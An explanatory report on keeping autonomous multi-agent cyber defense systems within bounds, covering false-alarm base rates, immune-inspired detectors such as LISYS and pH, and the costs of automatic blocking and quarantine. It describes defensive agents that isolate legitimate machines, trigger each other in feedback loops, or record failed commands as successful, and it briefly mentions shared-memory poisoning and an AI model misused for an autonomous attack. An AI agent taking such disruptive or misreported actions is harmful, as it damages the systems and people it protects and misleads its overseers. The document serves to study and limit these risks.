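# Keeping autonomous multi-agent cyber defense systems within bounds

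## What autonomous cyber defense collectives are and what bounds they have

An autonomous cyber defense collective is a group of software agents that jointly defend a computer network and act partly on each other's output. Each agent is a program that uses information about the network to choose an action and carries it out without a person typing the command. One agent might watch traffic while another judges whether someone has stolen a password and another cuts a laptop off from the network. People write the policy, and in most organizations they still approve the drastic steps.

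The main argument for building such a group, or defensive collective for short, is speed. Microsoft (2026) reports that one phishing campaign took roughly fourteen days, while similar activity about a year later took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) dates the first documented autonomous cyberattack to September 2025, when the AI company Anthropic detected that someone had set its Claude model to work breaking into several networks with little human direction. A defense in which a person must read and approve every step will often be too slow to stop such attacks.

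An agent that can disconnect an intruder can also disconnect the payroll server, and at night nobody may be available to stop it. Self-attack is harm that a defense does to the legitimate systems, users or traffic it protects. It resembles autoimmune disease, in which the immune system damages the body's own tissue.

### The cycle in one small office

An office with two dozen employees, about thirty workstations and a few servers could produce around a million audit records a day. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives that figure for an almost identical hypothetical installation. An audit record is a line in a log showing, for example, that a user logged in, a program started or a file was opened.

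Every defensive collective runs the same loop, which starts with observing records such as logs. For example, the logs might show that at 3:10 one morning the bookkeeper's account logged in from an unfamiliar address and opened 400 files in a minute. An agent then classifies the event as an attack or as legitimate. Anomaly detection flags activity that is unusual for that user or machine, while policy detection flags activity that someone decided in advance to forbid. The bookkeeper's login and file access would trigger an anomaly detector, but the user might be the bookkeeper, working from abroad and late with the quarterly accounts. In that case the alarm is a false positive, a legitimate event that the defense classifies as an attack.

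Next the agent chooses a response. It could demand a second proof of identity, suspend the account, or isolate the workstation from the rest of the network. These are all response actions, meaning steps that change the defended system, whereas leaving a note for the morning shift is not. The agent then sends its command to a component that can execute it, such as the firewall or the login service.

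The agent then tells the other agents. *AgenticCyOps* (Mitra, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to arrange this. A central orchestrator can track the overall situation and supervise the other agents, which makes it a natural trust anchor but also a single point of failure. Or the agents can message each other directly, which is more resilient but gives a compromised agent a path to its neighbors. In the office, the message might be that the bookkeeper's account is compromised, and the agent on the file server may then treat every file that account opened as suspect. The loop then repeats on a network that the response has already changed.

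### From immune systems to language models

Researchers have built this cycle out of very different parts. In the 1990s, some modelled detectors on the immune system, as in the network monitor LISYS. Swarm designs of the 2000s, such as Digital Ants, sent many simple programs wandering from machine to machine. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, staged the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs found, exploited and patched software flaws without human help. Dotterrer and colleagues point out that those programs worked only on the file formats and classes of flaw the contest had fixed in advance. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, moved the task to real open-source software.

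Other groups trained teams of agents by trial and error in simulated networks. These agents quickly choose containment actions or adjust firewall rules, but they struggle when a network differs from the one they trained on. Most new security operations products are now built on language models, which have the broad knowledge and ability to read context that the earlier agents lacked.

### What runs at the end of 2026

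The clearest commercial example of a defensive collective is Microsoft Perception, which became generally available on 17 November 2026. Its red agents look for ways to break in, its blue agents investigate attacks and triage alerts (sort out which ones deserve attention), and its green agents rank weaknesses and coordinate repairs. According to Microsoft, the agents hand work to each other automatically, run with the least access they need, log every action and ask for approval before critical ones. By Microsoft's count, the triage agent can handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical queue. Customers can also set triggers that start an investigation before an analyst opens the alert. Forrester's *Microsoft’s Project Perception Announcement And How To Implement It Right* reports that the first demonstrations covered only web applications, where green agents could write a repair and submit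 it as a proposed code change.

Even within Microsoft's own range, some important actions don't need a person's approval. Automatic attack disruption, a feature of the company's Defender XDR suite, suspends accounts and cuts off devices by itself. Administrators set an automation level for each group of devices, and Microsoft's documentation states that attack disruption runs without manual approval even at the "Semi" level. An administrator could reasonably expect otherwise, because that level requires approval for remediation in core folders. In one case Microsoft describes, the machine was fully isolated 128 seconds after the first high-severity alert, before the attacker's second-stage program could establish itself.

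Other products also act autonomously. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) introduced vulnerability shielding, a preview feature that is on by default. It temporarily protects unpatched systems, and applies these protections autonomously during an active attack. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) described a generally available agent that contains high-confidence identity threats without waiting for a person.

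Most organizations give AI less autonomy than the products allow. Darktrace's *Cybersecurity Operations*, a vendor's survey from 2026, found that 14% of security professionals let AI take some remediation actions independently, 70% let it act only with human approval, and 13% limit it to recommendations. Estimates of overall AI adoption vary widely. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports research by the security firm Flashpoint in which only 25% of security teams had actively deployed AI. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (SANS Institute, 2026), which had 444 respondents, found that 79% of security operations centers (the teams that watch an organization's networks) used some AI or machine-learning tool, though only 36% had made it part of a defined workflow. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap, since a team can have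 an AI tool without actively deploying it.

The 70% who rely on human approval may well be relying on people who already cannot keep up with alerts. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey by Dropzone AI, another vendor, in which 55% of security alerts were never investigated or validated and just 2% of organizations said they fully investigate every alert.

### Four bounds

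The word "autonomous" is too coarse for comparing these systems. One agent may restart any server but must ask first, while another may suspend accounts without asking but never touch a server. Four bounds describe these differences.

The asset bound sets which machines, accounts and data an agent may touch. Microsoft lets administrators exclude particular users and groups of devices from automated responses, so the office could exclude its payroll server. But the exclusion also affects automated investigation of those devices, and Microsoft advises against using it for more than a few.

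The strength bound limits how strongly an agent may act and for how long. Microsoft's attack disruption can isolate a device, a feature still in preview. The isolation blocks most of the device's traffic but leaves its connection to the security services open. It is also time-limited and restricted to devices involved in the incident. Because the isolation expires, a wrongly isolated workstation would eventually reconnect even if nobody noticed the mistake, while a wrongly deleted file might be lost permanently.

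The reach bound limits how far an agent may act beyond its own network. Blocking an address at the office firewall is within the bound. Breaking into the server an attacker is using to erase stolen files is far outside it, and that server may belong to another victim. Some actions fall in a gray area between these. For example, attack disruption can now act in Okta, a login service, and in Amazon's cloud, where the customer owns the accounts but another company runs the machines.

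The authority bound specifies who may authorize an action and, separately, who may stop it. For example, attack disruption can isolate a device without prior approval, but an operator can release the device at any time. The authorizer need not be human. Mitra and colleagues propose that an independent verifier check every consequential action before execution. They allow the verifier to be a set of other agents, with human review when the check fails. The protection this gives depends on how independent the verifier is, which also matters a great deal for false alarms.

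### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that ten of the office's one million daily events are attacks. The base rate, the share of all events that really are attacks, is then 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that the detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of legitimate events. Both figures sound excellent. On an average day the detector catches 9.9 of the ten attacks, and it also raises an alarm on 0.1% of the other 999,990 events, which comes to 1,000. So about 1,000 of its 1,010 alarms are false. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that any given alarm is real:

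$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.00001\times 0.99}{0.00001\times 0.99+0.99999\times 0.001}\approx 0.0098$$

That is about 1%. People who hear "99% detection" tend to guess something far higher, because they leave the base rate out.

Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection, with slightly different inputs: two intrusions a day that leave ten records each. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even if the detector caught every intrusion. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, the same detector would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Lowering its detection rate to 70% would then reduce the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%. That share depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach 1 in 100,000 while catching even half of attacks, because adjusting a detector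 to catch more attacks also makes it raise more false alarms.

Axelsson acknowledged that these inputs were assumptions, not measurements, but the conclusion is fairly robust. If the number of attacks rose tenfold, to a hundred a day, ten out of eleven alarms would still be false.

Axelsson worried that the security officer would soon learn to ignore every alarm. Agents with the power to act would have the opposite problem, because they would respond to every alarm. In an office with thirty workstations, a thousand wrongful responses a day is more than thirty per machine. Sensible products therefore do not act on single events. Attack disruption, for example, isolates a device only when analysis of a whole incident indicates with high confidence that an attacker is using it as a foothold. This stricter test reduces false alarms, but it will also let some real attacks run longer.

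### What changes when there are several agents

The collective could have a second, equally accurate agent examine each of the 1,010 alarms, and act only if both agents agree. If the two agents err independently, the second dismisses all but about one of the 1,000 false alarms and confirms 9.8 of the 9.9 real ones. A confirmed alarm then has about a 91% chance of being real, compared with 1% for an alarm raised by one agent.

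The value of a second opinion depends on the agents being independent. Two agents that read the same logs, or run on the same language model, will tend to misread the same unusual but harmless events. If the second agent repeats one in ten of the first agent's mistakes, 100 false alarms remain and the chance that a confirmed alarm is real falls to about 9%. If it treats the first agent's verdict as evidence, its opinion may add no information. The rule for combining verdicts also matters. If five independent agents each act on their own alarms, the office gets nearly 5,000 false alarms a day and catches, on average, only about 0.1 more attacks a day.

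Mitra and colleagues observe that a corrupted entry in the agents' shared memory can keep misleading all of them across sessions, whereas a corrupted command fails only once. An attacker can plant such an entry, but an accidental misclassification would have the same effect.

Agents can also trigger each other's defenses in a feedback loop. When one agent isolates the office's file server, thirty workstations start retrying their connections and failing. A second agent, which watches for unusual traffic, detects a burst of failed connections from every machine at once, which looks much like a spreading infection. It isolates some workstations, which causes more failures. Each agent has followed its rules, and there was no attacker. A single program could fall into the same loop, but its designer would at least see both the rule for isolating machines and the rule for responding to failed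 connections.

Some actions do harm only in combination. Microsoft warns its customers about one such pair. Attack disruption disables accounts that an intruder has taken over, but many companies also run a routine script that re-enables any active employee's account that is off. If both run, the script may restore the intruder's access in the middle of the attack. Combined actions can also damage the defended system directly. If the office's two file servers back each other up, isolating either one is harmless, but if two agents each isolate a different server, the office loses access to its files.

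Bounds on individual agents do not limit their combined effect. If each agent may isolate only one machine, thirty agents can still disconnect all thirty workstations on a network without breaking the rule. A limit on strength must therefore apply to the whole collective, so some part of the system must count the actions of all agents and be able to refuse the next one.

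## Immune-inspired detectors and how they attack their own network

The human immune system defends the body with trillions of cells, and no part of it counts their actions or can refuse the next one. It can work without such limits because each action is tiny. Hofmeyr and Forrest write in *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System* that the immune system is robust partly because a few mistakes by individual cells are not catastrophic. In the 1990s, they and their colleagues at the University of New Mexico tried to protect computers in a similar way. They developed a general framework called ARTIS and a version of it, LISYS, that monitors a network.

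LISYS only raises alarms, but Hofmeyr and Forrest hoped to connect it to an automatic response that would deny suspicious machines access to services. They compared wrong responses to autoimmune reactions. LISYS's false positives therefore indicate how often such a response would have attacked its own network. A related system, pH, did act on its alarms and could freeze a user's whole desktop.

### Learning what is normal

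LISYS looks at the packets that open TCP connections, which carry web pages, email and most file transfers. Each packet contains the addresses of the two computers and a port number, which identifies the service, such as email. LISYS compresses these into a string of 49 bits: 8 for the local machine, 32 for the remote one, 1 for the direction and 8 for the service. Immunologists call the body's own material "self" and everything else "nonself". In LISYS, self is the set of connections that normally occur on the network. On the university network that Hofmeyr and Forrest recorded, self contained 3,900 of the 563 trillion possible strings.

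A detector is also a string of 49 bits, which LISYS generates at random. It matches a connection if the two strings agree in at least r consecutive positions, and Hofmeyr and Forrest set r to 12. LISYS compares each new detector with all traffic for four days. If the detector matches anything in that time, LISYS discards it and generates another. Otherwise the detector becomes mature, and LISYS treats its later matches as signs of an attack. This process, called negative selection, resembles one in the thymus, an organ behind the breastbone, where immature T cells that react to the body's own proteins die.

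Negative selection needs no examples of attacks, so it can catch new ones. But it assumes that attacks are rare during training. If an intruder is active throughout training, LISYS will discard every detector that could have caught the intrusion.

Each of the 50 computers holds 100 detectors and decides alone, so the false alarms of all 50 add up. In *A Machine Learning Evaluation of an Artificial Immune System*, Glickman, Balthrop and Forrest (2003) explain the drawback of a seemingly simpler design, in which a list of normal connections is divided among the computers. Each computer would have to consult the others before calling a connection abnormal, and if one computer failed, its share of normal traffic would start to look like an attack. When a computer with negative detectors fails, the network misses more attacks but raises no extra false alarms, which is much safer for a defense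 that acts on its alarms.

### Gaps and false alarms

The chance that two random binary strings of length l agree in at least r consecutive places is approximately

$$P(\text{match})\approx 2^{-r}\left[\frac{l-r}{2}+1\right]$$

The factor 2^(-r) is the chance that r particular bits all agree. The run of agreement can start at the first bit, which gives the 1 in the brackets. It can also start at any of the l − r later positions, but it counts as a new run only if the bit before it disagrees, which happens half the time.

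For l = 49 and r = 12, the probability that a detector matches a random string is 19.5/4,096, or about 1 in 210. One computer's 100 detectors would then match about 38% of random strings, and all 5,000 detectors together would match almost all of them. Lowering r by one roughly doubles the number of strings each detector matches, so at r = 8 a detector matches one string in 12.

A few broad detectors cover a lot, but they leave gaps that no number of detectors can fill. Suppose connections are strings of six bits, r = 3, the normal connections are 000100 and 110111, and an attacker's connection is 000111. The attack shares its first four bits with the first normal string and its last four with the second, so every run of three bits in it also occurs, in the same place, in a normal string. Any detector that matches the attack therefore also matches normal traffic, and negative selection discards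 it. Strings like this are called holes. A real attack can be a hole when it combines familiar pieces, such as a known address and a commonly used service.

Raising r removes holes but makes false alarms more likely. Hofmeyr (1999), in *An Immunological Model of Distributed Detection and Its Application to Computer Security*, points out that holes tend to lie close to the normal connections in the training data. Normal connections that training missed are likely to fall in these holes too, where no detector can raise a false alarm about them. The same holes that can hide a well-disguised intruder can therefore also prevent false alarms about a new printer.

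LISYS tries to get around holes by having each computer scramble the bits in its own way before comparing them. An attack that falls in a hole on one computer may then be detectable on another. Hofmeyr and Forrest found that this improved detection by up to a factor of three for attacks that resemble normal traffic. When Glickman and colleagues gave every computer the same scrambling on a later data set, average performance didn't change significantly.

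### Restraining the detectors

Negative selection leaves some detectors that match normal traffic, so LISYS has further mechanisms to limit them.

A mature detector must collect ten matches before it raises an alarm, and its count falls by about one a day. This activation threshold suppresses false alarms from rare, scattered events, such as an occasional visit to the tax office's website. Hofmeyr and Forrest tried thresholds from 1 to 10 and found that false positives fell almost in proportion as the threshold rose. An attacker can stay below the threshold by making few connections and spacing them out.

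The sensitivity level works in the opposite direction. When a detector registers its first match, LISYS temporarily lowers the threshold for every detector on that computer. In a simulated attack from many addresses at once, lowering the threshold improved detection by up to a factor of ten. It doesn't suppress false alarms and could well add some, because a burst of unfamiliar but legitimate activity also lowers the threshold.

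In costimulation, a human operator has one day after a detector raises an alarm to confirm that the connection is hostile. If no confirmation arrives, LISYS deletes the detector. Similarly, T cells die if they bind to something without receiving a second chemical signal, which usually comes from damaged tissue. Costimulation suppresses repeated false alarms from the same faulty detector, and it cut the overall false-alarm rate to about a third. It also saves work, because the operator can ignore false alarms.

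The weakness of LISYS is that it treats an unanswered alert as harmless. If the operator is on holiday during a real attack, LISYS deletes the detectors that caught it. Many security teams leave alerts uninvestigated, and for them LISYS would slowly lose its ability to detect attacks. If LISYS instead treated silence as approval to respond, it would act on every false alarm the operator didn't reject. Neither default is good, but a LISYS that misses attacks at least leaves the network running.

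When an operator confirms a detector's alarm, the detector can become a memory detector, which needs only one match to raise an alarm and has no limit on its lifetime. Hofmeyr and Forrest presented LISYS with 1,000 unfamiliar connections between internal machines, and it detected 25% of them. Twenty days later it detected 75% of the same set. Memory doesn't suppress false alarms. If the operator confirms one by mistake, the faulty detector becomes far more sensitive and remains until someone lets one of its later alarms expire unconfirmed.

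LISYS deletes ordinary mature detectors at random, after 14 days on average, and trains replacements on current traffic. This reduces false alarms from detectors whose training no longer matches normal traffic. It also moves the gaps in coverage, so an attacker who finds one can't rely on it for long.

### Two causes of self-attack

Detectors can raise false alarms when their training misses some of the network's normal activity. Suppose the office runs its payroll once a month. A four-day training period has only about a 13% chance of including that day, so most detectors mature without encountering the payroll connections. When Hofmeyr and Forrest cut training from four days to half a day, false positives rose from 1.7 to 15 a day. Longer training reduces false alarms, but detectors are useless while they train, and an intruder's activity has more time to be treated as normal.

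The other cause is that normal activity changes after training. If the office replaces its file server, even a detector trained on every connection of the previous year will be out of date. By the matching formula, a connection to the new server would match about 18 of the roughly 3,850 detectors that are mature at any time. This estimate is rough because the formula treats connections as random strings, but it shows that many detectors can wrongly flag the same connection. Once people use the server regularly, these detectors raise alarms. LISYS deletes each detector a day later, and the replacements are trained on traffic that includes the new server.

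As long as LISYS only raises alarms, this is a nuisance that goes away on its own. If it also controlled the firewall, it could block the office's new file server in the first days of use. If normal activity keeps changing quickly, LISYS has to replace detectors so often that many are always in training, which leaves fewer to catch attacks.

### How often LISYS was wrong

Hofmeyr and Forrest recorded 2.3 million connections on a network of 50 computers over 50 days. They removed the traffic to web and file-transfer servers, which has no stable normal pattern because new machines constantly connect to them. In 30 simulated runs, LISYS raised an average of 1.76 false alarms a day and detected all seven real incidents in the test. If each false alarm had blocked a connection, LISYS would have wrongly blocked about twelve connections a week.

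The result is impressive, but the test was easier than defending a real network. It simulated normal traffic by drawing connections at random from the recording, in proportion to how often each had originally occurred, so normal activity never changed. The test therefore measured the harm from incomplete training but gave almost no evidence about the harm from changes in normal activity.

Balthrop, Forrest and Glickman, in *Revisiting LISYS*, used a smaller but better understood data set of 22,329 packets, collected from six computers over two weeks in November 2001. They tested a simplified LISYS, without costimulation, memory, sensitivity levels or scrambling. An activation threshold of 10 again worked well. False positives fell roughly linearly with training time, whereas Hofmeyr and Forrest had found an exponential relationship. An r of 10 worked better than 12, though Balthrop and colleagues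 did not fully understand why. In a group of five attacks, only a denial-of-service attack (which floods a service to make it unavailable) and an attack on a file-transfer server stood out clearly from normal traffic.

Glickman and colleagues ran the most demanding test. They recorded 62 days of traffic from a network with 17 active machines, kept it in its original order and filtered out much less of it. The full LISYS raised 4.1 false alarms a day and flagged 61.4% of attack packets. This network carried about 6,200 packets on a typical day, while the earlier one carried 25,000. LISYS therefore raised a false alarm about once every 1,500 packets, compared with once every 14,000 in the first study.

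LISYS did this badly even though Glickman and colleagues had raised the activation threshold from 10 matches to 100 and the training period from 4 days to 20. They tuned these settings on part of the test data, which probably made the result look better than it should. The higher threshold also made short attacks harder to detect. LISYS detected the denial-of-service attack in 119 of 120 runs, but an attack on the firewall in only one. That attack consisted of 12 packets, so it could hardly ever have reached the threshold.

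Glickman and colleagues compared LISYS with a simple program that memorized every packet from the first 30 days and flagged anything else. The simple program caught 97.7% of attack packets but raised 101.7 false alarms a day. When they added costimulation and approximate matching to it, it raised about 20 false alarms a day and still caught 80% to 98% of attack packets. A team that can read 20 false alarms a day would be better off with this version of the simple program. If each alarm triggers a response, LISYS's 4 false alarms a day are much better than 20, although 4 is still a lot for 17 machines.

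The comparison also gave some evidence about the effect of changing network activity. When both were trained for 30 days, a version of LISYS that never replaced its detectors raised more false alarms than one that did.

### Slowing a program down instead of killing it

Most automatic responses kill a program or cut off a machine outright. Somayaji and Forrest (2000), in *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, argue that false positives will never disappear, so a response should do little harm when it is wrong. Their system, pH (process homeostasis), runs inside Linux and slows suspicious programs down.

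It works by monitoring system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. For each program, pH records which calls occur shortly before which others. Once this profile stops changing much, pH treats it as the program's normal behavior. A call is then anomalous if it follows a recent call in a way that the profile doesn't contain. pH counts the anomalous calls among the program's last 128, and the delay doubles with each one. With the setting that Somayaji and Forrest used in their experiments, a program with n recent anomalies waits

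$$0.04\times 2^{n}\ \text{seconds}$$

before each call. One anomaly costs 0.08 seconds per call, which few people would notice. Four cost 0.64 seconds, and ten cost 41 seconds. Programs make so many calls that ten anomalies bring one almost to a halt.

Somayaji and Forrest tested pH against three attacks. One exploited a Linux flaw through the mail program sendmail and caused 47 anomalies in a single process. pH imposed delays of at least two hours, which effectively stopped it. The other two targeted the remote login service and looked almost normal, causing only four or five anomalies. Delays made these attacks slow and frustrating, but the attackers still got in. To stop them, pH needed a harsher rule that prevents a program that is behaving abnormally from starting another program.

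pH also slowed legitimate programs on the researchers' own computers. The first victims were small monitoring programs, such as a desktop clock and a battery meter. They make the same few system calls over and over, so pH soon concluded that it knew their normal behavior. Then the user moved a window, the clock did something new, and pH slowed it down. These programs took a few days to settle, and users had to intervene several times.

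pH caused more serious trouble when it delayed the X server, which controls the display. The user's entire session could freeze, and a delay during startup or shutdown could leave the video hardware in a bad state. Starting and stopping the X server a few times during training prevented most of these problems. These were all self-attacks caused by incomplete training. pH used the number of system calls to determine when it had enough training data, but a program can make an enormous number of calls without doing much that is new. The behavior of large programs such as the Netscape browser, by contrast, never settled into a profile, so pH never slowed them and gave them no protection.

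Later results were better. *Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis* (Somayaji, 2002) reports that in the best case a user had to intervene only once every five days.

A delay is easier to undo than a termination because the program still exists. If pH wrongly slows a word processor, an administrator can cancel the delay with one command, and the unsaved document is still in memory, whereas killing the word processor might lose it. A delay also gives a person time to investigate while the suspicious program can do very little.

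A long delay can still break a network connection, as termination would, because other programs may give up waiting. Somayaji and Forrest also suggest killing any program that pH has delayed for a long time, perhaps 30 minutes. That would stop an attacker who is willing to wait out the delay, but it would also lose a user's work if a false alarm went uncorrected over lunch. A user whose screen has frozen may also need a second computer to give the command that unfreezes it.

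### Looking for damage instead of strangers

LISYS and pH both treat unfamiliar activity as suspicious. *Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection* (Kim, Bentley and colleagues, 2008) attributes the many false positives of anomaly detectors to their inability to keep up with changes in legitimate use. It lists danger theory as one of the three main lines of immune-inspired work on intrusion detection. The immunologist Polly Matzinger proposed in the 1990s that the immune system responds mainly to signs of damage, which would explain why it tolerates food and harmless bacteria although they are foreign. By the same logic, a defense should leave a new file server alone because it does no harm, even though it is unfamiliar.

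The dendritic cell algorithm applies this idea to computers. Dendritic cells collect material from the body's tissues and present it to T cells. In the algorithm, each artificial cell collects the names of active programs or connections, along with measurements such as error rates and traffic levels. The designer decides in advance which measurements indicate danger and which indicate safety. When a cell has collected enough, it labels every program or connection it holds as dangerous or safe, depending on which kind of measurement was stronger. The final score for a program or connection is the share of its labels that were "dangerous".

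This should prevent many false alarms about new but harmless activity. However, the algorithm gives programs higher scores if they are active when something goes wrong. A backup program that always runs while the server is overloaded may get a high score although it did nothing unusual. But an intruder who quietly copies files may cause no measurable damage until it is too late to stop them.

A defense that acts on its conclusions carries a further risk, because its response can cause the damage it looks for and start a feedback loop, as isolating a file server can. Hofmeyr and Forrest considered using a drop in system performance as the second signal for LISYS, in place of the human operator. That version would have needed a way to tell an attacker's damage from damage caused by its own response.

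Other designs obtain a second signal more safely. An early virus detector from IBM, which Kim and colleagues describe, exposed decoy programs to a suspected virus. If a decoy became infected, the suspect was almost certainly a virus, because a legitimate program has no reason to alter a decoy. The test also harms nothing that anyone uses, but IBM's researchers published no performance figures for it. A system called CDIS let detectors costimulate each other, which is faster than asking a person but only helps if the detectors make different mistakes.

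### Can negative selection handle real traffic?

LISYS examines only each connection's addresses and service. Kim and Bentley argue in *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System* that this is far too little, because many attacks take place inside connections that look normal from the outside. They described each connection with 33 fields, such as its duration and number of packets, and gave each field one of ten values. When they required a match in four consecutive fields, their computer produced no valid detectors in a day, because every candidate also matched normal traffic.

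With nine fields, it produced a detector about every 70 seconds. But each detector now covered so little that 1,000 detectors caught less than 16% of the attack traffic. They also flagged about 13% of the normal traffic that was not in the training data, so they could barely distinguish attacks from normal traffic. Kim and Bentley calculated that detecting 80% of attacks would take 643,775,165 detectors and 1,429 years of computing. These figures seem about nine times too high. Putting their settings into the general form of the matching formula gives some 71 million detectors and about 160 years. The corrected figures still support their recommendation to use negative selection only to filter out bad detectors, while another method evolves good ones.

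Balthrop and colleagues replied that the settings had caused much of the trouble. With ten possible values per field, each step in r changes a detector's coverage by a factor of about ten, compared with two for binary strings. The jump from four to nine therefore changed coverage by a factor of about 100,000, and Kim and Bentley tested no values in between. Balthrop and colleagues also objected that the traffic covered only about 16 minutes, which was too short to learn what is normal.

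The reply shows that Kim and Bentley had not ruled out negative selection in general, but not that the method works on richer data. Balthrop and colleagues conceded that LISYS needed to examine traffic in more depth. They cite an informal estimate that even a perfect detector limited to connection-opening packets would catch at most about 40% of the common kinds of attack. LISYS was fairly accurate and used little computation partly because it examined so little of the traffic. The evidence for it was also narrow, since all three data sets came from one university department.

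### How far the autoimmunity analogy holds

The immune analogy fits the causes of self-attack well. Some of the body's proteins never appear in the thymus, so T cells can mature without learning to tolerate them, just as detectors can mature without being exposed to monthly payroll traffic. Requiring a second signal, a remedy borrowed from immunology, reduced LISYS's false positives, whether or not the designers had the biology exactly right.

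The immune analogy works less well for the consequences of errors. The body can lose thousands of cells without harm, but an office may have only one payroll server. Hofmeyr and Forrest attribute the immune system's tolerance for error to the small effect of each action. A network defense doesn't gain that property by copying how immune cells detect things, so designers have to build it into the response, as Somayaji and Forrest tried to do with delays. Even then, a delay that is trivial for a clock program can be disastrous for the program that controls the screen.

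The immune analogy is also a poor guide to human control. Hofmeyr and Forrest admire the immune system because it needs no outside control and offers no way to impose any. In autoimmune disease, the lack of any way to impose control is a large part of the problem. The human operator in LISYS and the command in pH that cancels a delay had no real counterpart in the body.

Human attackers can plan around a defense in ways that microbes can't. Microbes evolve to avoid detection, but an intruder on a computer running pH could read the stored profiles, because any user had access to them. Somayaji and Forrest warn that an attacker could also provoke a healthy program into unusual but harmless behavior. pH would then slow the program down, and the attacker would have disabled it without breaking into it.

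## Automatic blocking and quarantine that harms the defended system

Few defenses are as mild as pH, which only slowed programs down. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a more typical defender, run by a language model, which could add firewall rules, stop suspicious programs, change passwords and other credentials, isolate machines or set up decoys. Many products also disable accounts and quarantine suspicious files by moving them to a place where no program can run them.

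### What a wrong response breaks

The table starts with the response that is easiest to undo.

| Response | What a mistake cuts off | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Block an address | Everyone on the network from whatever is at that address | Delete the firewall rule |
| Disable an account | One person or program, on every service the account can open | Re-enable the account and rerun any jobs that failed |
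| Isolate a machine | Its user, or everyone who relies on it if it is a server | Release it, if it can still receive commands |
| Quarantine a file | Every program on the machine that needs the file | Put the file back, if the machine still starts |
| Delete a file | Every program on the machine that needs the file | Restore a backup, if there is one |

Automatic responses differ in how many people a mistake affects. Quarantining a file usually affects one machine, and isolating a laptop affects one employee. Disabling an account locks its owner out of everything that account gives access to, and blocking an address can cut the whole office off from its email if the address belongs to the email host. The target can change this order, since isolating a server may do more harm than blocking an address.

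Side effects can also make a response worse than it looks. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) describes several problems its team had while building a test network. They had planned to let their agents remove user accounts, but the simulated attacker mostly took over the main administrator account, and removing that account broke the machine. Their first version of isolation also stopped the isolated machine from sending alerts, so the agent could no longer detect anything that happened on it. Some commands never ran because a queue was full, but the agent treated them as successful.

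Several responses would often stop the same attack, and *Toward an Intent-Based and Ontology-Driven Autonomic Security Response* (2025) proposes looking for the smallest one that is sufficient. In its example, an attacker tampers with the part of Linux that checks logins, and the defense could stop the malicious process or restart the machine. Stopping the process is far less disruptive, but which response works better depends on whether the attacker can survive a restart.

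### When a response is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that an attack is real, D the damage that the response would avert, H the harm it would do if there were no attack, and C the cost of acting in either case, such as a technician's time. Responding is worthwhile when

$$p\,D > (1-p)\,H + C$$

Solving for p gives the lowest probability that justifies the response:

$$p > \frac{H+C}{D+H}$$

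Suppose two agents agree that a laptop is infected, but they sometimes make the same mistakes, so the chance that they are right is only 9%. Isolating an infected laptop might avert $20,000 of damage. Isolating a clean one might cost $100 in lost work, and checking and releasing the laptop might cost $50 either way. The expected benefit is 0.09 × $20,000 = $1,800 and the expected cost is 0.91 × $100 + $50 = $141, so the agents should isolate the laptop. The same is true whenever the chance of infection is above about 0.75%.

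Now suppose the same alarm concerns the server that holds a hospital's medication records. Isolating the server could prevent $1,000,000 of damage by an intruder. But isolating it by mistake would stop nurses from checking doses and force the hospital to postpone operations, which might cost $500,000, plus $1,000 for the technicians. The expected benefit of isolation is $90,000 and the expected cost is $456,000. The agents should leave the server connected unless the probability of an attack is above about 33%.

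They could still block the server's connection to the internet while the wards keep their access. This milder response might avert $600,000 of damage, and a mistake might cost only $20,000. The expected benefit would then be $54,000 and the expected cost $19,200, so the milder response is justified although full isolation is not.

These dollar figures are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate. D includes only the damage that this response prevents, which may be little if the intruder already controls ten other machines. H depends on what the other agents have done, so an agent that calculates H separately for each laptop will underestimate the harm of isolating the last laptop still connected.

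### A test that counted both kinds of cost

Nyberg and colleagues measured this tradeoff on a network of 37 virtual machines with simulated employees, who exchanged email and opened files. An automated attacker spent two hours trying to take over machines. Defenders could shut a machine down or block its traffic to other parts of the network. They incurred a penalty for as long as the attacker controlled a machine, and another for as long as they kept one shut down or blocked. The penalty for blocking was half the penalty for shutting down.

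The attacker had two modes. The "guided" attacker took the fastest path to the payroll server, while the "exploratory" one chose machines more randomly and took over more of them. These are the average costs when the simulated employees were active:

| Defender | Guided: attack | Guided: response | Exploratory: attack | Exploratory: response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 10,875 | 0 |
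| Fixed rule: act on every alert | 1,479 | 8,046 | 2,050 | 10,107 |
| Trained agent | 1,435 | 11,770 | 1,815 | 12,456 |
| Agent trained with false and missed alerts | 1,655 | 4,157 | 3,032 | 5,565 |
| People | 2,141 | 815 | 1,806 | 1,069 |

Doing nothing beat all three automated defenders against the guided attacker. The defenders reduced the damage from the attack, but their responses did far more harm than they prevented. The best of them would have matched doing nothing only if attack damage had counted about 3.4 times as much. Against the exploratory attacker, who did more damage, only the agent trained with false and missed alerts did better than doing nothing.

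The simulated employees roughly doubled the rate of false alerts. The fixed rule in effect treats every alert as certain, and against the guided attacker the employees also doubled its total cost, from 4,721 to 9,525. Training with unreliable alerts made an agent more cautious, and it chose to wait 94% of the time, compared with 85% for the agent trained without them.

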